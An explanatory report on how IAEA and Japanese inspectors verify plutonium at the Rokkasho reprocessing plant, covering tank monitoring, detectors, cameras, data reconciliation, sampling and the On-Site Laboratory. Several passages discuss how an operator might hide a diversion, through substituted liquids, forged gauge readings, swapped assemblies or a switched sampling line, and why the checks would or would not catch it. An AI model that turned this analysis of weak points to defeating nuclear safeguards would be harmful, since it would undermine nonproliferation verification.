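A dip tube measures the liquid as a whole, and only a small part of that liquid is plutonium. In the example tank, each cubic metre of solution weighs 1,400 kg and contains 2 kg of plutonium, or 0.14% by weight. If someone replaced some of the solution with a plutonium-free liquid of almost the same density, the gauges might show nothing unusual, and inspectors would need a sample to detect the substitution.

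Density measurements are more informative when the solution is concentrated. A tank at the Tokai conversion facility could hold solution with more than 180 g of plutonium per litre. If a tenth of that plutonium were missing and nothing replaced it, the density would fall by more than 1%, which the gauges could easily detect. For the same reason, a harmless liquid to substitute for the solution would be harder to find.

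Evaporation can look like a slow theft of solution because both lower the level in the tank, but only evaporation raises the density. If 0.1 litres of water evaporates each day from 300 litres of solution with a density of 1,450 kg per cubic metre, the tank loses 3 litres in 30 days and the density rises by about 0.3%, because all the plutonium stays in the tank. If someone had removed 3 litres of solution instead, the density would be unchanged and about 550 g of plutonium would be gone. A difference of 0.3% is roughly twice the typical disagreement between tank and laboratory measurements at Tokai, so inspectors could probably distinguish the two cases after a month, but not after a day.

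Matching volumes also has limits when the solution changes between one tank and the next. It works well for a direct transfer through a pipe, but in an extraction column the plutonium moves from one liquid to another, and in an evaporator most of the water leaves. The volume going in need not equal the volume coming out, so inspectors have to compare the amounts of plutonium instead, which again requires samples.

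### Checking one tank against another

Related measurements can still make a single signal difficult to falsify. Suppose someone removes 100 litres from a full tank and alters its gauge reading to hide the loss. When the tank next empties, the receiving tank will gain 100 litres less than the first tank appears to have lost. The forger must alter the receiving tank's reading too, and perhaps a third. The altered readings must also agree with the density of the samples and with JNFL's declarations. Suzuki and Burr, in *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities*, use the term self-authentication for checks on monitoring data that use the data themselves.

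Staff at the Tokai conversion facility routinely made one such comparison, checking that the density from the dip tubes matched the density of the laboratory sample after correcting for temperature. The dip-tube measurement depends on pressure and the laboratory measurement on how a small tube vibrates when it contains the liquid, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other in the same way. If the densities disagreed, staff had to investigate and measure again at once, because the solution had to stay untouched until the inspection was complete. Hosoma reports that such a disagreement happened only once.

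Small irregularities in the data can also help detect false data. A real tank loses a little water every day, and its volume reading jumps when the operator turns the stirring air on or off. A recording replayed from last week would show these changes at the wrong times. Someone who knows the plant well could fabricate more convincing data, but it would have to match what JNFL did that day.

These checks are weakest where the operator controls every sensor involved. JNFL could in principle alter the signals from two of its own gauges so that they agreed. The 12 independent gauges are important because, when solution passes directly from one of JNFL's tanks to a tank with an independent gauge, a false figure has to match a reading that JNFL does not control. Inspectors can also bring a portable pressure gauge, or take a sample at short notice.

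None of this gives inspectors absolute proof that a signal is genuine, and even a genuine pressure reading will give the wrong volume if the tank was calibrated incorrectly. But cross-checks force a forger to get many separate details right for as long as the missing solution would affect the data.

### Why the Thorp leak went unnoticed

The leak at Thorp in 2004 and 2005 was far larger than the discrepancies that inspectors hope to detect at Rokkasho. If the leak was steady over the nine months before BNFL's staff were certain of it, the plant lost more than 9 cubic metres of solution a month, nearly enough to fill the example tank. Each month's loss contained about 21 kg of plutonium. Even an ordinary industrial gauge could measure that much solution if it was in the right place.

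The shipper/receiver difference that eventually exposed the leak came from figures BNFL already had. The power stations' estimates are uncertain, so the gap would not have been obvious on the first day. But eight months passed before it looked odd to the safeguards staff, well beyond even the three-month goal for plutonium in spent fuel.

A transfer check like the one at Rokkasho might have found the leak much sooner, because it compares the two ends of a pipe directly and does not depend on the power stations. It would have needed a gauge on the tank upstream of the broken pipe, sensible alarm limits, and someone assigned to follow up the alarm. Follow-up is easy to neglect in a system that runs without inspectors present. After enough false alarms, staff may assume that the next shortfall is also just liquid in a pipe.

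Following up an alarm also takes time that inspectors may not have. Burr and colleagues write that, judging by Rokkasho, reprocessing plants take up an inordinate share of the IAEA's resources. Unattended monitoring can reduce the hours inspectors spend reading gauges, but someone still has to ask JNFL why 9,500 litres left one tank and only 9,000 arrived in the next. They have to ask before later transfers mix fresh solution with the solution in question.

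## Unattended detectors and cameras, and the system that reads them

Solution monitoring covers plutonium only while it is dissolved. For the fuel assemblies, the powder and the waste, the IAEA and Japan rely mainly on unattended radiation detectors, scales and cameras. Most of this equipment cannot measure plutonium as accurately as a calibrated tank and a laboratory sample. Much of it shows only that a certain kind of object passed a certain point at a certain time, and inspectors check that record against JNFL's declarations.

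### Counting fuel into the ponds

When a cask arrives, staff lower it into one of two underwater unloading pits. A machine lifts out the fuel assemblies one at a time and carries each through a narrow canal to a temporary pit. An underwater cart then takes it to one of three storage pools, which together hold about 12,000 assemblies. *Integrated Monitoring and Reviewing Systems for the Rokkasho Spent Fuel Receipt* (Yokota, Ishikawa and colleagues, 1998) describes the monitoring system for this area, which had to handle up to 1,000 assemblies in 90 days, or about 11 a day.

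Every assembly has to go through one of the two canals, so the designers put the detectors there. Each canal has four watertight tubes, two on each side, and each tube contains a neutron detector and a gamma-ray detector. A passing assembly produces a peak in the signal from one tube and then from the next, and the order of the peaks gives its direction. For example, if the tubes are 50 cm apart and the assembly moves at 5 cm per second, the peaks come 10 seconds apart. If the detectors on one side fail, those in the two tubes on the other side can still show which way the fuel went.

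Using both neutron and gamma detectors also helps inspectors identify the object. Spent fuel emits both kinds of radiation. Casks sometimes bring other used reactor parts, such as the metal boxes that surround certain assemblies, but according to Ehinger and Johnson these emit gamma rays and no neutrons. Inspectors can therefore tell that spent fuel entered or left the storage area and that nobody substituted an inert dummy. The signals do not show how much plutonium an assembly contained, and inspectors would probably not notice if a few fuel rods were missing.

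An underwater camera in each canal films both the fuel and the tubes, in case someone tries to hide an assembly by putting shielding in front of the detectors. Two more cameras in each unloading pit confirm that the casks leave empty. Another 12 cover the storage area from above, with overlapping views from opposite sides.

In the 1998 design, radiation above a threshold also made the canal cameras record five frames a second instead of one every three minutes. An assembly that took 30 seconds to pass would usually fall between two of the slow frames, but it would appear in 150 of the fast ones. Filming at the fast rate all day would have produced 432,000 frames per camera, compared with 480 at the slow rate. The designers limited how long a trigger could last so that a faulty detector or a stationary radiation source could not use up the tape.

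### Following an assembly into the shear

The next step is to show that the fuel that left the pools went into the shear. The equipment has to work next to heavily contaminated cells, so its developers put a camera and radiation detectors inside a tube that keeps them clean, according to *Integrated head-end and verification system (IHVS) at RRP* (2004). Four of these units reach through the cell walls and record each assembly as it enters the feeding cell, moves to the shear on a tilting crane and is cut up. In each of the plant's lines, a radiation-resistant camera inside the cell also films the shear.

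Inspectors read the number on each assembly using two of JNFL's own cameras on each line, which Ehinger and Johnson note have no authentication. The number determines which power station's estimate inspectors compare with the measurement in the input accountability tank. If JNFL swapped two assemblies that contained different amounts of plutonium, a false picture of the number could hide the swap. The inspectors' own detectors might not expose it, because they would show an assembly going into the shear whichever one it was.

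### Measuring plutonium in waste by its curium

After the acid has dissolved the fuel, some plutonium remains on the hulls. Rinard and Menlove (1996), in *Application of Curium Measurements for Safeguarding at Reprocessing Plants*, explain why a detector cannot measure it directly. Gamma rays from the fission products hide those from the plutonium, and neutrons from curium hide the plutonium's neutrons. Curium is another element that forms in the reactor. It enters the plant only in spent fuel and leaves only in the waste, so the inspectors measure the curium instead and calculate the plutonium from it:

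P = C · R

Here P is the mass of plutonium in a waste container, C is the mass of curium calculated from the neutron count, and R is the grams of plutonium per gram of curium. For the hulls, the On-Site Laboratory determines R from the input tank sample. Rinard and Menlove's model assembly contains 3.4 kg of plutonium and 8.2 g of curium, so R is about 415. At that ratio, a drum of hulls with 0.015 g of curium should contain about 6 g of plutonium.

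Rinard and Menlove recommended measuring the drums of hulls directly. They rejected the alternative, measuring the curium in the assemblies and in the input tank and subtracting, because of the accuracy it would need. Four model assemblies, enough to fill one drum with hulls, contain about 33 g of curium, and only 0.01 to 0.02 g ends up in the drum, so the subtraction would have to be accurate to a few hundredths of a percent.

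Rokkasho has three neutron counters on each of its two hulls lines. Three more camera-radiation units record each drum's number and follow it from the filling station to the counters and on to storage. JNFL measures the hulls differently, by firing neutrons into the drum, a method sensitive to material that can fission. A disagreement between the two results could reveal a fault in either.

The formula assumes that the fuel left on the hulls has the same ratio of plutonium to curium as the fuel that dissolved. Ehinger and Johnson report that specialists still disagree about this. The ratios could differ because longer irradiation produces more curium per gram of plutonium, and the middle of an assembly receives more irradiation than its ends. If most of the undissolved fuel came from the ends, the detectors would underestimate the plutonium. R also roughly doubles over 18.1 years, because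 half of the main curium isotope decays in that time while most of the plutonium remains. Because of JNFL's long delays, some of the fuel will be much older than the designers expected, and a batch that mixes old and newer fuel could have a different ratio on the hulls than in the tank.

If R were 50% higher on the hulls than in the solution, the example drum would contain about 9 g of plutonium instead of 6 g. Rinard and Menlove expected an 800-tonne plant to fill 400 drums a year, so the error would come to 1.2 kg a year. That would distort the accounts but is well below a significant quantity.

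The measurement is more useful for catching a large change. In the simulated diversion with weaker acid, the undissolved share of the fuel rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the curium in each drum should rise about fivefold. A detector could pick up that increase even if the ratio were wrong by half. A rise to 0.15% would be harder to distinguish from a change in R, but it would put only about 4 kg of extra plutonium into the hulls over a full year.

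The high-level waste presents the same problem on a larger scale. Rinard and Menlove estimated that the glass would contain 5 to 6 kg of plutonium a year in 800 canisters. But their model canister contains 27.5 g, and 800 such canisters would hold 22 kg. The annual total could therefore be between less than one significant quantity and nearly three.

Inspectors want to establish that each canister contains the expected curium and that its contents are glass. The neutron detectors use uranium-235, which responds strongly to slow neutrons, and uranium-238, which responds only to fast ones. Water slows neutrons down, so a high proportion of slow ones would suggest that the canister contained liquid. The detectors' positions also let inspectors confirm that the canister is full. Cameras and radiation monitors on the route make sure that JNFL does not send the same canister through twice. If all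 the checks agree, the IAEA can treat the plutonium as practically irretrievable and end safeguards on it.

Crates of lightly contaminated rubbish go through a counter that also relies on curium. JNFL supplies the ratio, which depends on the building the rubbish came from. If someone put plutonium-rich rubbish into a crate from a different building, the result could be badly misleading. Curium can't be used to measure waste from the later stages, because the process has already removed it. Inspectors therefore remeasure a random selection of these containers in person. For drums from the conversion process, a gamma-ray measurement takes about 15 minutes and should detect less than 1 g of plutonium.

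### Weighing and counting the powder

With the curium gone, most of the neutrons from the powder come from the plutonium and its surroundings, so inspectors can measure the plutonium more directly. *Conceptual designs of NDA instruments for the NRTA system* describes the instruments Los Alamos was planning for the conversion area as part of near-real-time accountancy. The finished plant has 142 neutron detectors on the glove boxes, the sealed enclosures where JNFL makes the MOX powder.

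These detectors follow the powder through the process, estimate how much is in the glove boxes at the monthly inventory, and show how much remains after a clean-out. Each group of up to eight detectors sends its signals to one of 30 hubs. A fibre-optic loop carries the data to a computer, which records the time, and another computer calculates where the plutonium is.

That calculation has to allow for neutrons from neighbouring boxes. Suppose each detector counts 100 neutrons a second for every kilogram in its own box and 20 for every kilogram in the box next door. If the first box contains 2 kg and the second 1 kg, the first detector counts 220 a second and the second 140. Dividing each count by 100 would give a total of 3.6 kg, although there are only 3 kg. The computer has to solve for both amounts together:

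100·a + 20·b = 220

20·a + 100·b = 140

Here a and b are the masses in the two boxes, and solving the equations gives a = 2 and b = 1. The calculation for 142 detectors is longer but also depends on the response figures, which JNFL and the inspectors checked by putting known amounts of plutonium into the boxes during active testing. The calculation also requires the isotopic composition of the solution that fed the process, because different plutonium isotopes emit different numbers of neutrons.

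Ehinger and Johnson don't say how accurate the glove-box detectors are. In-place measurements at the older MOX plant at Tokai had an uncertainty of about 15%. If Rokkasho's glove boxes contained 40 kg of plutonium, a 15% error would be 6 kg. Newer equipment and better calibration may well reduce the error, but it would be risky to assume that the glove-box measurements are as accurate as the tank measurements. From the glove boxes, powder goes to a temporary store with its own neutron detectors, 18 on each line, which show how many containers are present and estimate the plutonium in them.

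Inspectors make their most careful measurement after JNFL has filled a product canister with three cans of powder. The canister goes into a shielded chamber with two rings of neutron detectors. A fissioning nucleus releases several neutrons almost at once, so the instrument can distinguish fission from other neutron sources by counting neutrons that arrive together. In the powder, these fissions come largely from plutonium-240, so inspectors can estimate the mass of that isotope from the count and divide by its share of the plutonium to get the total. If the count corresponds to 2.4 kg of plutonium-240 and the isotope makes up 24% of the plutonium, the total is 10 kg. If JNFL declared a share of 20% instead, the calculation would give 12 kg, and 2 kg could be missing without anyone noticing. Three gamma-ray detectors, one facing each can, therefore check the declared composition.

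Moisture also causes errors because it slows the neutrons and changes how many the detectors count. The two rings contain different amounts of material that slows neutrons, so comparing their counts can correct for moisture. Lyman reports that an instrument for plutonium scrap at Tokai had a precision of only 10% to 50% when the scrap was contaminated with moisture or other impurities, compared with an international standard of 4%. Fresh product powder should be much easier to measure.

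The chamber also contains a scale accurate to within 0.042%, or 42 g for a 100 kg canister. JNFL puts each canister in the chamber empty and again when it is full, and a camera reads its number both times. Weighing is much more precise than counting neutrons but cannot distinguish plutonium from other powders, so the two measurements complement each other.

### Why inspectors watch the store

After the measurement, the canister has to reach the store without anyone opening or exchanging it. Neutron detectors along the corridors record its passage and direction, and eight cameras cover the two routes. Together they preserve continuity of knowledge from the measuring chamber to the store.

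The alternative would be to keep measuring the same canisters. Suppose the store contains 500 canisters and receives 40 more each month, and that it takes an hour to fetch, measure and return one. Measuring all of them every month would take 540 of the month's roughly 730 hours. If the earlier results remain valid, inspectors need only 40 hours to measure the new ones. Measuring a random sample would save little if each canister contained a significant quantity, because inspectors would have to measure 95% of them for a 95% chance of finding a single emptied one. Repeated measurements would also require JNFL to keep moving plutonium for no commercial purpose.

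The IAEA and Japan followed the LASCAR forum's advice and put the store under two independent kinds of surveillance. One is a pair of cameras above the storage pits. The other is a set of neutron detectors at the entrance hatch, the unloading position and the staff door, plus a metal seal on the back door. Another camera reads the canister numbers when a switch on the rail or the hatch triggers it. To remove a canister undetected, someone would have to avoid the pit cameras and also get it past a neutron detector or the seal.

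The cameras and neutron detectors are independent only if no single event can disable both. A power cut that outlasted any batteries could do so. The seal needs no electricity, but it protects only one door. The backup power supply is therefore part of the safeguards system.

The uranium store uses less automation. Inspectors periodically choose bottles at random, set up a portable scale and detector, and ask JNFL's staff to bring the bottles to them. Four cameras cover the route to the storage bays, and when a bay is full, inspectors block and seal the rail into it. The slower method is reasonable because the detection deadline for low-enriched and natural uranium is a year, according to Lyman.

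### Matching the records

One movement of fuel produces a radiation record, a video record and a declaration from JNFL, and someone has to confirm that all three describe the same event. For the ponds, Yokota and colleagues developed software that makes the first comparison automatically. It searches the radiation record for peaks, then looks for a declaration and a video trigger whose times match within a tolerance that the inspector sets. It also checks that the order of the peaks matches the direction of movement that JNFL declared.

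The table shows a hypothetical morning, with a tolerance of five minutes.

| JNFL's declaration | Radiation record | Triggered video | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02, into storage | 10:03, into storage | 10:03 | Reconciled |
| 10:40, into storage | 10:41, out of storage | 10:41 | Inspector must review |
| None | 11:15, out of storage | 11:15 | Inspector must review |

The software labels each row as reconciled, partially reconciled or unreconciled. From any row, an inspector can open the radiation graph or the video at the right moment. The inspector can then add a comment and reconcile the row by hand if there is a good explanation. The software also has to realign the records when one is missing. Otherwise a single forgotten declaration could make it compare every later movement with the wrong entry.

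If assemblies move every 20 minutes, a tolerance of five minutes allows each declaration to match only one passage. With a tolerance of 15 minutes, a declaration could match two, and an undeclared movement might escape notice. But if the tolerance is shorter than the usual delay in JNFL's records, honest declarations will fail to match. The designers also had to keep the clocks synchronized, so the equipment adjusted them to a master clock once a day.

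The pond software became part of the integrated inspector information system (I3S), a much larger central system in the inspectors' office at the plant. Inspectors also use the software for data from the shear and the hulls. I3S combines these data with the tank data, the laboratory's results and JNFL's declarations. Ehinger and Johnson listed requirements based on the experience of building I3S. They want declarations to include schedules and operating information as well as quantities, so that the software can alert inspectors when JNFL changes its plans or completes an activity. The software should evaluate data as they arrive, flag discrepancies and prepare summaries for reports. Inspectors should be able to trace a summary back to the original records.

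Each instrument also has to report its own condition, which specialists call its state of health. Otherwise, if a neutron detector counted nothing unusual all night, inspectors could not tell whether nobody had moved any plutonium or the detector was broken. The pond software checks for missing or out-of-order data and for periods without mains power.

Johnson and Ehinger also insist that the inspectors' system should have no physical connection to the plant's operational systems, so that it cannot interfere with them. For example, an error in the inspectors' software should not be able to close a valve. The separation also keeps the IAEA from having to argue with JNFL about who caused a shutdown. Inspectors can still receive a copy of a sensor's signal, as they do for the less important tanks, provided that no signal can travel back to the controls.

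### Workload, repairs and people

The plant's more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems produce hundreds of signals, and footage from its roughly 70 cameras is especially demanding to review. If every camera recorded one frame every three minutes, the slow rate used in the canals, they would produce 33,600 frames a day. An inspector who could check five frames a second would need almost two hours to review them. A thief could also act unrecorded for up to three minutes between frames, and recording more often would lengthen the review. Ehinger and Johnson say that the cameras take up a great deal of inspectors' time even with better review software. They believe the parties installed cameras in many difficult places where a more inventive automatic system might have worked.

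Repairs also take up inspectors' time. If each of the 142 glove-box detectors failed once in ten years on average, one would fail about every 26 days. If each of 50 larger systems failed once in two years, there would be 25 more failures a year. Johnson and Ehinger warn that heavy maintenance can defeat the purpose of unattended equipment. They want instruments to report enough about their faults for the IAEA's technicians in Vienna to tell an inspector what to do. Modular equipment would help, since the inspector could swap a broken part for a spare kept at the plant. The two redundant sets of detectors in the ponds also help, because a repair can wait without leaving a gap in the record.

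The late start on I3S added to the work. Johnson and Ehinger say that JNFL, the state inspectorate and the IAEA all found it "costly and frustrating" to design data systems when the plant was almost built. Each needed its own system, and the systems had to exchange data while letting each party reach its own conclusions. JNFL had to measure, calculate and report its figures quickly, because inspectors needed them to make comparisons, however fast their own software was.

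The IAEA has nevertheless chosen a similar approach for the MOX fuel plant that JNFL is building on the same site. Chew, Emmer and colleagues, who work for the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL, report that this approach includes extensive shared systems for unattended measurement and surveillance. Those involved evidently think it is worth repeating, but the site is just as far from Vienna and they may have had few alternatives.

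Ehinger and Johnson judged trained inspectors in the plant to be the most valuable resource, even with so much automatic equipment on site. This is an opinion, and they offer no measurement of how much the inspectors' observations added. Their account of Karlsruhe suggests why they hold it. That plant was small enough for inspectors to learn their way around and recognise which activities were routine and which needed questions. A neutron detector in a corridor cannot do this, because it records only what it was designed to record. An inspector might notice a new hose beside a glove box, or a technician working where no work was planned. Learning what is normal takes longer at Rokkasho because the plant is so much larger, and spending two hours a day looking at video leaves an inspector less time to do it.

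## Taking samples and analysing them in the On-Site Laboratory

Many instruments at Rokkasho depend on measurements that only a laboratory can make. A tank gauge gives the volume of a solution but not how much plutonium is in each litre. The neutron counters for the MOX powder need the plutonium's isotopic composition (the share of each type of plutonium atom), and the hulls detectors need the ratio of plutonium to curium. Inspectors therefore take small samples from the process and send them to the On-Site Laboratory, where IAEA and Japanese chemists analyse them.

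If a vial holds 10 millilitres and the tank holds 10 cubic metres, the chemists test a millionth of the solution. Their result applies to the whole tank only if JNFL mixed the contents well, the sample came from that tank, and nobody altered it on the way to the laboratory. Experience at Tokai had shown that when inspectors do not take a sample by hand, they need a way to verify its source and to protect the sample until it is analysed.

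### The journey of one vial

Inspectors use JNFL's automatic sampling system, which the IAEA and Japan modified so that the inspectors could follow their own samples. Ehinger and Johnson describe how the system works.

The IAEA prepares a sampling plan, and the inspectorates give JNFL a schedule. A feeding machine holds the inspectors' empty vials, which are small polyethylene containers with almost no air inside. When JNFL gives the command, the machine releases a vial into a network of aluminium tubes, where it travels in a protective cartridge, driven by air pressure at about 20 metres per second.

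Switches in the tubes guide the vial to one of 23 sampling benches in six buildings. Each bench can serve up to 24 vessels and has a separate needle for each. The needle for the chosen vessel pierces the vial's seal, and the vacuum inside the vial draws in solution. The vial then travels through the tubes to the laboratory.

The vacuum gives some protection against the use of a vial that someone has already opened. Piercing the seal lets air in, and a vial full of air would draw in little or no solution. Someone with the right equipment could presumably restore the vacuum, so inspectors also need to know where the vial has been.

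JNFL has light-beam sensors along the tubes to check that vials take the right route and do not get stuck. The inspectorates own and control separate detectors that record the vial's travel times between the feeding machine, the bench and the laboratory. Suppose the bench is 300 metres from the laboratory and the trip back should take 15 seconds. Stopping the vial for 20 seconds to exchange it would more than double that time. A bench 40 metres farther away would add two seconds, so the timing also helps to show which bench the vial visited. The detectors also monitor vials going to JNFL's own laboratory, which makes it hard to send an inspector's sample there first.

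The timing of a vial's journey does not show which tank the solution came from. If someone connected a needle to a different tank, the journey would look normal. Ehinger and Johnson say one purpose of the inspectors' system is to confirm these connections, but passage detectors cannot do this alone. Comparing the density measured in the tank with that of the sample, as staff did at Tokai, can help. If the tank's dip tubes give 1,400 kg per cubic metre and the sample gives 1,380, the difference is 1.4%, or ten times the typical disagreement at Tokai. But this comparison would not reveal a switch between two tanks containing nearly the same solution.

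Evaporation can also spoil a sample. If the solution in the vial loses 1% of its volume as water evaporates, its plutonium concentration rises by about 1%. For a tank that contains 20 kg of plutonium, inspectors would then overestimate the amount by about 200 g, which could hide a loss of the same size. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that designers of future plants re-examine sampling systems for evaporation as well as for vulnerability to tampering.

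### Why inspectors cannot sample every tank at once

Ehinger and Johnson say the system far exceeds anything available before, despite its trouble with simultaneous samples. Judging by the layout, one reason for that trouble may be that vials for many tanks have to share the same tubes and switches.

If the system can deliver one sample every ten minutes, sampling 12 tanks would take two hours. If the plant processed 32 kg of plutonium a day, 2.7 kg would pass through it in that time, about a third of a significant quantity. The first and last samples would therefore reflect the plant's state at different times. Inspectors can use the tank records to correct for transfers in between, but the correction adds errors.

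Having to schedule samples well in advance also weakens random checks. JNFL dispatches the vials, so it has to know which tank the inspectors have chosen before they get their sample. An operator that had made a false declaration about one tank could use this warning to prepare an explanation, or to move solution if the monitoring allowed it. Letting inspectors choose the tank at the last moment would give the operator less warning, but it would require a more flexible network and perhaps more tubes.

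### Measuring with X-rays

The laboratory opened on 20 December 2004, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center. It is inside JNFL's analysis building but belongs to the regulator. Staff from the center and the IAEA handle the samples there in shielded cells and glove boxes.

Their first choice for most samples is K-edge densitometry, because it is quick and leaves the sample intact. An element absorbs X-rays much more strongly once their energy passes a certain threshold, called the K-edge. The instrument sends X-rays of many energies through the solution and compares the fraction that gets through just below the threshold, T₁, with the fraction just above it, T₂:

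c = ln(T₁ / T₂) / (Δμ · d)

Here c is the concentration of the element, d is the thickness of the liquid, and Δμ is the jump in absorption at the threshold. If Δμ is 3.5 square centimetres per gram, the liquid is 2 cm thick, and T₁ is four times T₂, the concentration is about 0.2 g per cubic centimetre, or 200 g per litre.

Dissolved spent fuel contains too little plutonium to measure accurately this way. Venkataraman, Shah and Smith (2024), in *Application of Hybrid K-Edge Densitometry in Reprocessing Facilities*, give an example with 276 g of uranium and only 1.85 g of plutonium per litre. A hybrid instrument therefore makes a second measurement. The incoming X-rays cause uranium and plutonium atoms to emit X-rays at different energies, and a detector compares the two signals to find the ratio of plutonium to uranium, about 0.0067 in this example. The chemists multiply this ratio by the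 uranium concentration to get the plutonium concentration.

Venkataraman and colleagues report a precision of 0.3% or better for the uranium and about 1% for the plutonium in such a sample. For an input batch with 32 kg of plutonium, 1% is 320 g. These precision figures are for the technique in general, not from measurements at Rokkasho. Achieving them takes careful work, because a sample more than 0.3 mm out of position can cause an error of over 0.1%.

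The standard procedure is to measure each sample three times, for 1,000 seconds each time, which takes 50 minutes. One instrument running day and night could measure at most 28 samples a day. If inspectors took 12 samples for a ten-day inventory check, one instrument could measure them in ten hours.

Researchers at Karlsruhe developed the hybrid instrument in the late 1970s and 1980s. The small reprocessing plant there needed faster results for its input and product solutions, and IAEA inspectors took part in the analyses at a nearby laboratory. Rokkasho, a far larger plant, also needs fast results.

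### The slower method and its substitute

Isotope dilution mass spectrometry is more precise but takes longer. The chemists add a known amount of a particular isotope, called a spike, to the sample and mix the two. They measure the ratio between the spike and the plutonium that was already there. Suppose the sample contains none of the spike isotope, and the chemists add 1 mg. If they find two atoms of the original plutonium for each atom of the spike, the sample contained about 2 mg of plutonium. Losing some of the liquid after mixing has little effect on the ratio, because both kinds of atom are lost in the same proportion.

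To measure the ratio, a mass spectrometer heats a prepared sample until atoms evaporate and become electrically charged. A high voltage accelerates them into a magnetic field, which bends the paths of light atoms more than those of heavy ones. The instrument can then count the isotopes separately.

However, some atoms of different elements have almost the same mass. Uranium-238 is hard to distinguish from plutonium-238, and americium-241 from plutonium-241. The chemists therefore have to separate the elements chemically before using the spectrometer, and this separation takes a lot of time. Kim, Bosko and Nakazawa warn in *A rapid determination of high concentration Pu in safeguards samples* that the laboratory might miss its deadlines if the K-edge instrument failed and every sample had to go through this procedure.

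They and their co-authors from the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center developed a faster method that doesn't require chemical separation. It uses a gamma-ray detector to measure plutonium-238 and plutonium-241, and the mass spectrometer to measure the plutonium isotopes that aren't obscured by isotopes of other elements with nearly the same mass. They tested it on 182 samples of pure plutonium solution and 74 samples of mixed uranium and plutonium, taken at Rokkasho between 2010 and 2017. The results differed from those of the slower method by no more than 0.15% for pure plutonium and 0.10% for the mixtures. In a tank holding 50 kg of plutonium, a 0.15% difference is 75 g.

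This is good evidence that the substitute works for the later stages of the process, because it comes from real samples. But the mixtures contained only one to two times as much uranium as plutonium, and a sample from the input tank contains more than 100 times as much, so the test does not show that the substitute would work there too.

### Comparing results with other laboratories

The IAEA (2012) lists the On-Site Laboratory as its third laboratory for safeguards samples, alongside two at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the results from Rokkasho are as good as those from Seibersdorf. This claim needs regular testing, since an instrument can drift without any visible fault.

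Laboratories can check for systematic errors by analysing portions of the same material and comparing their results. Suppose two laboratories each measure five portions, with a random error of 0.1% per measurement. Their averages should differ by only about 0.06% through chance. If they differ by 0.2%, at least one laboratory probably has a systematic error. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether the error persists. The On-Site Laboratory has taken part in more of these exercises, in Japan and abroad, since 2008.

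Comparing measurements with an outside reference material is particularly important for a laboratory inside the inspected plant. JNFL did not determine the material's value, and the IAEA can hide that value from the analysts. The comparison tests the instrument and the staff together, but it cannot show that a later sample came from the declared tank.

### What the laboratory saves

During the TASTEX trials at Tokai, specialists tried preparing samples on resin beads to make them easier to transport to the IAEA's laboratories. Rokkasho sends its liquid samples straight to the On-Site Laboratory, so the chemists there can work with larger portions than the dried samples that go to Seibersdorf. JNFL can then return the leftover material to the process.

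On-site analysis gives inspectors faster results and better control of their samples. JNFL also benefits, because its staff prepare fewer samples, do much less shipping paperwork, and have fewer chances of an accident. Ehinger and Johnson list these advantages but don't estimate the money saved.

The Nuclear Material Control Center's budget gives a rough idea of what the On-Site Laboratory might cost to run. In fiscal 2026 the center has 3.48 billion yen for inspections and sample analysis throughout Japan. That sum has to cover the center's share of the On-Site Laboratory's running costs, as well as a second laboratory at Tokai. The On-Site Laboratory's total running costs could be higher than the center's share, because the regulator owns the premises and the IAEA has staff there.

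### Two inspectorates with the same instruments

The IAEA must be able to reach its own conclusion even though it shares the laboratory with inspectors who work for the Japanese state. Several parties control different steps between the tank and the final result:

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| IAEA | The sampling plan and its own evaluation of the results |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority and Nuclear Material Control Center | The laboratory premises, its safety rules and Japan's evaluation |
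| JNFL | The sampling equipment and the command that sends each vial |
| IAEA and Japan together | The vial tracking and the shared laboratory instruments |

Official descriptions differ on how separate the analyses are. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Missions of the NMCC* states that the center and the IAEA analyse the samples independently to reach independent conclusions. The Nuclear Regulation Authority writes that the two organisations analyse the samples "jointly or independently" and then evaluate the data separately.

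This difference matters if the shared instrument has a fault. If it reads 0.3% too high, two teams that evaluate the same measurement will both get a result 0.3% too high, and comparing their results will not reveal the error. Separate measurements on that instrument would expose random mistakes but could still contain the same bias. The IAEA is much better protected if it tests the instrument with its own reference material or analyses some samples by a different method.

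Ehinger and Johnson say a shared laboratory needs procedures to protect samples throughout the analysis and to control the instruments and their software. The inspectorates also have to decide when to share results, because a state that knew the IAEA's figure early could help the operator adjust its declaration.

Safety makes complete separation impossible. The Nuclear Material Control Center's safety rules require the head of its Rokkasho center to make IAEA staff follow Japanese law and the rules themselves, according to *保安規定の審査基準と保安規定との比較表*, which compares the rules with the regulator's criteria. The laboratory also shares some equipment with JNFL, whose employees and contractors carry out safety work there. These arrangements are reasonable in a building that holds radioactive material, but the IAEA has to protect its samples and data even when people from the inspected company have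 a good reason to be in the room.

### If the laboratory has to close

If an X-ray instrument fails, the chemists can continue the analyses with other methods, but a fire or contamination might close the whole laboratory. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023) explains what JNFL, the IAEA and the Japan Safeguards Office plan to do if the laboratory closes while the plant is running.

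The samples would be too numerous and need too much preparation to ship elsewhere, so the three parties decided to use JNFL's own analytical laboratory. It already has the equipment to analyse the plant's solutions, but JNFL designed it for process control and its own accounts. Kikuchi and colleagues, who all work for JNFL, acknowledge that it is difficult to authenticate the samples and analytical procedures there.

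The plan would keep results coming but make them less independent. If JNFL's staff analysed the sample with JNFL's instrument, the IAEA would be using the company's laboratory to check the company's accounts. Inspectors could reduce the problem by watching the work and including reference samples whose values JNFL did not know. They could also keep part of each sample under seal and analyse it when their own laboratory reopened. The later result could expose a false figure, though perhaps not within the one-month deadline for detecting a diversion.

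A long power cut or a fire could also disable both laboratories, because they share some equipment and the On-Site Laboratory is inside JNFL's analysis building. At full capacity, about 300 kg of plutonium, almost 40 significant quantities, would pass through Rokkasho in two weeks. If neither laboratory could reopen quickly, the inspectors would have to rely on gauges and previously measured concentrations, or JNFL would have to slow or stop the process.

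### Reviewing JNFL's own analyses

JNFL's laboratory results go into the operator declaration, so the laboratory matters even when the inspectors' laboratory is working. Inspectors analyse only some of the material, so they need to know how reliable JNFL's other figures are. JNFL analyses thousands of samples, according to *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014).

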